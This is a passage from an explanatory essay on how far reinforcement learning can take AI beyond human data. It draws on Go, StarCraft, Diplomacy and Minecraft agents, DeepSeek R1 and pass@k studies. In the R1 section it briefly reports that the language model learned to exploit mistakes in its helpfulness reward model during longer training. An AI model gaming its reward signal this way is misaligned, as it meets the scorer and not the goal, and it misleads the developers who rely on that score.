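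Liu and colleagues describe this as going from a fixed number of bits per attempt to a number that grows with the attempt's length. That is true of the training signal, but not of the evidence behind it. The notes are based on the model's existing knowledge, its attempt and the outcome, so a bare pass or fail still adds at most one bit of outside evidence. The thousands of token scores spread that bit over the places the model identifies as mistakes. A model that has learned enough from text to diagnose its own mistakes will use the bit far better, but one that misdiagnoses them will learn the wrong lesson from the dense signal.

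### Does RL need 10,000 times more computation?

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), is about what developers gain by increasing the computation for RL. He compares this with increasing inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers a question.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show scores on AIME problems as computation rises about 100-fold. Increasing inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore added about half as many percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in RL.

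The readings imply a little less than Ord's round number. RL added about 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a gain of 60 points would take 3.6 of these, or a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI graph covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies a factor of about 7,400. Ord's figure is reasonable for data this rough.

He then compared RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference helps about as much as 100 times more training. If RL takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would need a million-fold increase to match 100 times more pretraining, roughly the increase between successive GPT generations. In his view, RL had improved models with little extra computation because it started from almost nothing. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining computation adds only about 9%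 to the total, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before RL stopped producing gains for little extra computation.

Ord connected this poor scaling to how few bits RL learns from each token. One reader objected that a constant inefficiency can't explain it. If RL always needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on such a graph would shift right by a factor of 10,000 but be just as steep. The curve would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

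Longer attempts could have that effect. During R1's training, the average solution grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Total computation then rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more computation allows only ten times more steps. If progress depends on the number of tenfold increases in steps, RL's curve will be half as steep as it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord accepted that his first argument didn't have the right form to explain the second, and that longer attempts were part of the answer. The reader guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, which is still much more than 100 but far less than a million.

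Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a handful of points on a graph without numbers on its horizontal axis. A later version of the graph includes relative numbers, which confirm the 100-fold range, so the small number of points is the more serious problem. Epoch AI also argues that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. And OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the cost of o1 and o3. Epoch AI does agree with Ord that much of RL's benefit comes from letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, which someone has to pay for each time the model is used.

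### What published curves show

Khatri and colleagues provide the most detailed public measurements, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of RL computation C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. For the best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on the 8-billion-weight model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The recipe's ceiling was about 61% on problems held back from training.

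In one comparison, B was about 2 for this recipe. The formula then implies that using four times as much computation raises the gain from a fifth of what is possible to four-fifths. This is much steeper than Ord's estimate, but it covers only the gain available to one model on one set of problems. Going from four-fifths to 99% takes about five times as much computation, and no amount will get past the ceiling, A.

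In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it, while many other popular refinements mainly changed how fast the model reached it. To keep gaining from RL, developers therefore have to keep improving the rest of the system, including the model they start from. The measurements used mostly mathematics and repeated passes over about 53,000 problems, so they don't show how RL scales when developers add new tasks as fast as they add computing power.

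The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead rated agents trained by RL alone on an Elo scale, the kind used for chess players, which has no maximum. Ratings rose by a steady amount for each tenfold increase in computation, and the trend allowed predictions up to 100 times beyond the data. These agents weren't language models, but the result suggests that RL's gains appear to run out partly because tests have a maximum score. For language models, Cheng and colleagues derived both the S-shaped curve and the straight line as approximations to the same process. How well their fitted curves predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

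### Depth at the cost of breadth

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord hypothesizes that RL trades breadth for depth. A model can become extremely good at the tasks its developers chose, but it won't pick up thousands of unplanned skills, as models did when pretraining on everything from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice. Ord predicts fewer surprises of the kind that users found in GPT-3 and GPT-4, and expects high scores on targeted benchmarks to be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

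Cheng and colleagues' results partly support him. They used RL to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else.

RL may be narrow for reasons other than the shortage of bits, however. The same researchers trained both models by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations, a far denser signal, and this damaged their other abilities more than RL did. Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics. A dense signal about one subject evidently doesn't produce breadth either. Pretraining is broad because people have written about so many things, and developers could broaden RL by giving it more varied tasks. But they have to build each task and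 find a way to score it, whereas text already contains the words the model learns to predict.

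## What happened in games where both channels were tried?

A game has a set task and a way to keep score, so a system can practise for as long as its developers will pay for computation. Many games also have large archives of human play. Researchers can therefore train similar systems with and without human data, which is hardly possible for a language model. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used much smaller networks than today's, but they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two channels.

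### Go with and without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at the board game Go. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in expert human games and then improved by playing against itself.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random weights but no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the method in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network takes a board position and gives each move a probability, p, along with a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 simulated continuations and counts how often it tried each move. The counts become a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger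 moves than p does. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the forecast towards the real result. The sum has the same form as the pretraining loss for language models, except that the search's preferred moves take the place of a human author's next word. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. Every move supplies a training target, so the signal is much denser than one win or loss per game.

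After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the older version by 100 games to 0. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network with the new design to predict moves in human games. It played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within a day. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) estimates from the published curves that this took about 20 hours, and gives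 the final gap as 500 points.

The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, picking the move a professional had played in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Silver and colleagues write that it was also better at predicting who would win, but the errors they list, 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for self-play, show the opposite. A network that imitates people also learns their mistakes, and the training games came from amateurs, which made imitation a weaker guide to good play.

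Human data looks more useful when self-play follows it. AlphaGo Master learned from human games first, then improved by the same RL method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games didn't limit it to human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human games may not fully explain that gap, because Master also used hand-written descriptions of the board, and Silver and colleagues don't report how long it trained. The safest conclusion is that AlphaGo Zero lost nothing by training without human games.

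AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people had worked out about Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how it found joseki, the standard corner openings that people study, and Silver and colleagues report that it later preferred variations nobody had known. But it learned in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

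The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that the system had started from a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts his view that it was a hybrid that drew on its designers' knowledge, and his point that it couldn't handle variations of the game without more training. Silver and colleagues list what they had supplied, including perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotated or reflected positions are equivalent. People also designed the search. Marcus is right that the system didn't start from a blank slate, but none of this tells a player which moves are good, and the system learned that entirely from self-play.

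DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, which Silver has since used as a general argument for learning from experience. The approach now needs much less computation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a system trained from scratch on only seven GPUs over five months, without any search during training, and reports that it plays at about AlphaGo's level.

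### Why exploration failed in StarCraft

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time, without seeing most of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019, and its developers tested how much its performance depended on human data.

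In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a league of 12 agents against one another and against earlier copies, running each agent on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

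To measure the value of human data, the researchers ran smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races.

| How the agent used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all: RL from a random start | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

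On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, meant for complete beginners, is rated 418. RL without human data therefore produced an agent weaker than that opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with the example of aircraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops can benefit from aircraft only if it puts up the right buildings, produces the aircraft and flies them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. An agent that gets only part of the way has wasted resources and is more likely to lose, so RL discourages the early steps towards a better strategy. The agent is also very unlikely to complete the whole sequence by chance. If it had to choose 20 items in the right order and got each one right one time in ten, it would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts.

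The researchers took such sequences from recordings of human games. From each recording, they extracted the first 20 buildings and units the player had made, and during reinforcement learning they sometimes rewarded an agent for following the same order. This kept agents trying strategies that they would almost never have found themselves.

The most informative comparison is between different uses of the same recordings of human play. Ordinary RL added only 84 points to the imitating agent, but RL with a penalty for drifting away from human play added 464. Without that penalty, an agent that starts from human play probably soon settles on whatever beats its current opponents and stops using the rest of what it learned. With all the human guidance, RL added about 600 points, four times what it achieved from a random start. The two channels strengthened each other here, as they did in the OctoThinker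 experiment with language models.

These experiments don't prove that StarCraft can't be learned from scratch. Each used a limited amount of practice, and the full-scale league didn't test this because it started only with agents that had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019). Better exploration might have raised the rating of 149 considerably.

### Strong among copies, weak among people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 to win, and getting them without help is almost impossible. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the version that researchers use most, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

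Exploration failed in StarCraft, and it is also difficult in Diplomacy, where a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. DORA got around the difficulty by trying small changes to actions that already looked good, such as new orders for a few neighbouring units. In one position, only two actions would have saved a player. Random sampling had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either, and small changes to good actions are far more likely to work.

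In a two-player version of the game, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It trained without human games or extra rewards along the way. A better search for actions did what human recordings had done in StarCraft.

The seven-player game went very differently. If all seven players are equally good, each averages one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. When Bakhtin and colleagues put one SearchBot, an agent based on human games, among six copies of DORA, it scored 1.1%. When they put one DORA among six SearchBots, it scored only 11.0%. A single DORA also did badly among six copies from a separate training run, scoring 7.5% or 3.2% depending on which run the single copy came from.

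Allies need to make matching choices. Suppose two players can attack a third from the north or the south, and either attack works if both join in. Agents trained together might always choose north, while agents from another training run might always choose south. Each group plays well among its own members, but an agent from the first group placed in the second would support northern attacks that its allies never make.

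Even infinite computation would not ensure that agents trained only by self-play learn the conventions people use, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that has found an optimal strategy can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Games with cooperation offer no such guarantee, because there may be many equally good sets of conventions and people use only a few of them. The paper's clearest example is that agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

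Their solution was Diplodocus, an agent that learns by self-play but pays a price for departing from human habits. A network first learns from human games how likely people are to choose each action a, which gives a probability τ(a). The agent also estimates the score it can expect from the action, Q(a). After enough rounds of planning, it chooses the action with a probability roughly proportional to

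τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where λ sets how closely it sticks to human play. Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer order would raise the expected score by 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the agent picks the rarer order about 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01 the figure is about 45%, and at 0.001 it is practically 100%. When planning, Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, many of them high. It then uses a low value for its own move, so it expects people to behave like people while playing to win.

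To compare this with other uses of human games, the researchers had agents play games with a varied set of other programs. The agents below all had the same network design.

| How the agent used human games | Agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: self-play from a random start | DORA | 13% |
| Imitation plus search, without self-play training | HedgeBot | 14% |
| As a starting point for self-play | DNVI | 15% |
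| As a starting point, and as the source of candidate moves throughout training | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| As a standard to stay close to throughout training | Diplodocus-Low | 29% |

As in StarCraft, human games helped a great deal as a lasting constraint but little as a starting point. However, Diplodocus may have had an advantage because several of the test programs used the same planning method.

A tournament against people gave similar results. In each of 200 games, one program played six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error were about four points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best human player, but its lead over DORA was large.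 One expert who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which thought DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't allow for players taking revenge when revenge wasn't their best move.

### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so researchers often test whether an agent can obtain a diamond. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, make a stone pickaxe to dig iron ore, smelt the ore to make an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground.

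In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Video PreTraining*, a method for learning to play Minecraft from internet videos. A video shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a network to infer actions from video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which a second network then learned to imitate. After further training by reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Proficient human players usually need more than 20 minutes to make one.

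The researchers also trained an agent with RL from random weights, using the same rewards. It earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. As in StarCraft, RL was effective only after the agent had learned enough from human data to achieve its first successes.

A year later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues obtained diamonds without human recordings. Their system, DreamerV3, learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The agent then practises on predicted sequences, so it can learn much more from each step in the real game. Training took about nine days on one GPU, while the imitation stage of Video PreTraining took the same time on 720 GPUs.

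The two agents didn't face the same task, however. The OpenAI agent used a mouse and keyboard as a person would, and had to drag items around a menu to make anything. DreamerV3 could make an item with a single action, and its blocks broke more quickly. It also earned a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. DreamerV3 found diamonds without human recordings, but its simpler controls made early success much more likely, so its result doesn't show that an agent using a mouse and keyboard could do the same.

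In 2025, Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap returned to human recordings for Dreamer 4, which they trained on about 2,500 hours of OpenAI's recordings. The system built a world model from the recordings, learned to imitate the players, and then improved by RL inside the world model. In the real game, using mouse and keyboard, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. That rate is low, but the task takes more than 20,000 actions, and the agent had never played the real game during training.

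Dreamer 4 combines the two channels in an unusual way. Recordings of people playing Minecraft supplied the information about how the game behaves, including what happens when a player swings a pickaxe, and computation turned those recordings into a simulation in which the system could practise. This approach could be useful wherever real practice is slow or dangerous, as long as people have recorded enough of what can happen.

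### When can a system do without people?

The games suggest four conditions under which a system can learn well without human examples.

| Game | Unlimited accurate practice | Clear reward | Early success within reach | Free of human conventions | Result without human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beat the versions that had used them |
| Two-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a better search for actions | Yes | Beat top human players |
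| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Weaker than the "very easy" opponent |
| Minecraft | Yes, but slow | Only with milestones | Depends on the controls and method | Mostly | Almost nothing, or diamonds |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 32nd of 43 against people |

Accurate practice matters more than being given the rules. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned board games and Atari video games without built-in rules. It worked out how each game behaved from its own play. But MuZero could play as often as its developers liked, and each game always behaved in the same way. A system learning to treat patients could not practise so freely, and patients would not always respond in the same way.

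People can pass on what they know through a game's scoring instead of through examples, so a clear reward can hide a good deal of human knowledge. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents without learning from human games. But its developers wrote detailed rewards for it and, as Vinyals and colleagues note, also simplified some of the rules and hard-coded parts of its play. DreamerV3's milestones are a milder case. They include a wooden pickaxe and an iron pickaxe, from which an agent can learn roughly what route people take to a diamond.

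Early success is the condition that better methods can most help meet. DORA's search for actions and DreamerV3's world model each made progress on a problem where earlier researchers had relied on human data. A failure to learn a game from scratch may therefore be due more to the method than to the game, and a newer method could well succeed a few years later.

Human conventions are a different kind of obstacle, because an agent that has to cooperate with people needs to know what they expect, and it can't learn that from any amount of practice with its own copies. It could learn this by practising with people instead of reading their records, but that would still be the social channel, only much slower. The problem extends well beyond Diplomacy, since writing a useful report or negotiating a contract also depends on what other people will understand and accept.

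### Games that nobody has practised

All these agents had either a lot of practice at one game or a large archive of people playing it. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small games that are new to the player and come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game in the test.

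Language models could do almost none of it at first. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best score when the benchmark was released was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's model in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's model got that score with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

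The compute channel may not explain all of the rise. A model in ARC-AGI-3 has to learn each game through its own trials, but it brings a great deal of earlier learning to them. It has learned from human text what keys, doors and scores are, and how someone might test a guess about an unfamiliar machine. It may also have learned through RL to persist through long tasks, and its developers may have given it practice on similar games. Longer reasoning before each move also helps it use what it already knows.

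All of these could have changed between March and September, when the leading score passed from one company's model to another's. The 37-point difference between the harnesses shows that software outside the model can produce a large gain with the weights unchanged. The StarCraft experiments were informative because Vinyals and colleagues removed one use of human data at a time and retrained the agent. A comparable experiment for ARC-AGI-3 would let one copy of a model practise on games, show another copy recordings of people playing them, and test both with the same harness.

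## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what people wrote?

Nobody has yet trained a useful language model without human text, so language models have no counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. But developers can leave human examples out of the later stages of training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1.

### Reasoning without worked examples

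*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The researchers applied reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right format but ignored the reasoning. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back to earlier steps and try other approaches.

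DeepSeek's researchers hadn't taught the model to do any of this, but it may have learned from the people who wrote its training text. The researchers note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a good deal of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. The researchers use "pure" RL to describe only the last stage of training.

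R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed Chinese and English within a single solution and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, where no program can reliably mark the answer. To fix these problems, DeepSeek added human data back when it trained R1. It fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, many of them tidied-up versions of R1-Zero's solutions. It then used RL on checkable questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

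Next, the researchers had the model write many solutions, kept the best and mixed them with other material, such as writing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports a total of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on these, then ran a final 1,700 steps of RL, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The reward for helpfulness came from a reward model, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 steps because the language model learned to exploit its mistakes when trained on it for longer.

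| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the conversational examples | R1 after RL on checkable questions | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

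The human data made R1 much better at following instructions and answering general requests. It helped little with the hardest reasoning, and the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science.

The second column also shows how well text can pass on what RL has found. Training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, which is about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts to make. Learning from text was very efficient here, but only after RL had produced something to pass on.

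### More reliable, or more able?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that RL taught the model to solve new problems. It could also mean that RL made the model reliable at problems it had previously solved only now and then. Researchers try to separate these explanations with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the pass rate on a problem is p and the attempts are independent,

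pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average pass@k over a test is the share of problems the model can be expected to solve within k attempts. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success. If two of four attempts succeed, five of the six possible pairs include a success, so pass@2 is 83%.

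Suppose a base model solves each of ten test problems in 10% of attempts. RL raises the pass rate to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two, perhaps because the approach those two problems need rarely earned a reward during training.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 5 | 41% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 80% |

The model after RL is better for getting one good answer. But the base model can solve all ten problems, and with sixteen or more attempts it solves more of them than the RL model.

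Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, before and after RL. The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a test called Minerva, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

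Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

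Yue and colleagues also claim that RL reduces the range of problems a model can solve. Their main evidence is a longer training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems.

| RL steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
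| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. After step 150, it gained 16 points on the problems it was practising but only three on new ones, so it may have been memorising. That could account for much of the shrinkage. Of the six RL algorithms the researchers compared, three ended slightly ahead of the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts. All six ended ahead on an easier test, MATH-500.

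However, none of those leads was larger than 1.2 points, while single-attempt scores on the same two tests rose by 14 to 41 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary RL of this kind mostly improves reliability, but weaker evidence that it makes a model less capable.

### What the base model already knew

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so RL must have brought out an ability the model already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Since Yue and colleagues also relied mainly on Qwen models, part of their result may be specific to that family.

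The tiny adjustments that Morris and colleagues trained fit this explanation, but a Qwen model specialised in mathematics evidently needed a larger change than some other models. Training 196 numbers produced less than a third of the gain from training all its weights, and training 392 produced about 70%.

Distillation, unlike RL, did extend the range. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and the distilled version did better however many attempts the models were given. They conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher but not from current RL. However, R1 got much of its skill from RL, so RL may have done more for the large teacher than for the small models in these tests. R1 also started from a far larger base model, which may explain the difference.

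Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and limits reinforcement learning (RL). There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so without pretraining a model would almost never write anything worth rewarding. But a pretrained model mainly writes text that resembles its training text, so the attempts that RL can reward are mostly ones the model was already likely to make.

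The distinction between ability and reliability matters less on long tasks. Suppose a model can't recover from mistakes on a task that takes 200 steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 13% of the time. Even if RL only made single steps more reliable, it would make such a task feasible. This effect hardly shows up on tests made up of short competition problems.

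### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would give a different result. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia tried it with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Whenever progress stalled, they adjusted the settings or added data and began a new run from where they had stopped. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

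*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a model's performance on puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Boxnet, it has to plan how several agents will move boxes to matching targets.

| Puzzle | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, many attempts | After, many attempts |
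|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 14% | 100% | 100% (64 attempts) | 100% |
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% (4,096 attempts) | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 33% (8,192 attempts) | 48% |

On ordinary graph colouring, the original model could solve every problem within 64 attempts, so ProRL made it more reliable. Boxnet is better evidence of new ability, because a 14-point gap remained after more than 8,000 attempts. But the original model might have closed that gap with a million attempts, since no finite number of attempts can distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very small one. *The Invisible Leash* also lists puzzles on which the range shrank. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL dwindled after thousands of steps, and that performance sometimes got worse.

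### Can RL combine old skills into new ones?

A model may be able to do every part of a task but not put the parts together. If RL can teach it to combine them, RL can add something that pretraining didn't supply. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using made-up functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a word and g adds an x to the end, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tacx".

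The researchers first taught a model each function separately by next-token prediction, then gave it RL on problems that combined two. The model learned to handle pairs it had never seen and longer chains. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew that task's separate skills. Neither next-token training on the same problems nor RL on single functions had these effects. In their online account of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the base model catches up at large k only on tasks where it was already good.

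Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve short algebra problems, some of which the researchers then chained together. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data included no chains, RL produced no improvement, which the paper acknowledges is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

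*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for chains of four string functions. A model that went straight to RL stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first trained on worked examples of combinations reached about 40% before RL and 50% after it, with half as many training tokens. On a restricted set of functions, the scores were 48% and 61%.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings. RL's success depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training, as well as on whether it has the separate skills. Suppose the model knows every function but has a 50% chance of carrying each one out correctly within a chain. It will complete a chain of four about once in 16 attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. If the chance is 5%, it will succeed about once in 160,000 attempts, and RL will have almost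 nothing to reward.

Qu tested this in three small language models. RL did not improve those that could perform every skill reliably but never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get RL started. AlphaStar had needed recordings of human play for the same reason.

Developers therefore need to choose practice tasks carefully. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills did not reliably teach a model to combine them. An agent that has practised searching a database and updating a calendar separately may still fail to update the calendar using what it finds in the database.

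### Experiments that control the pretraining

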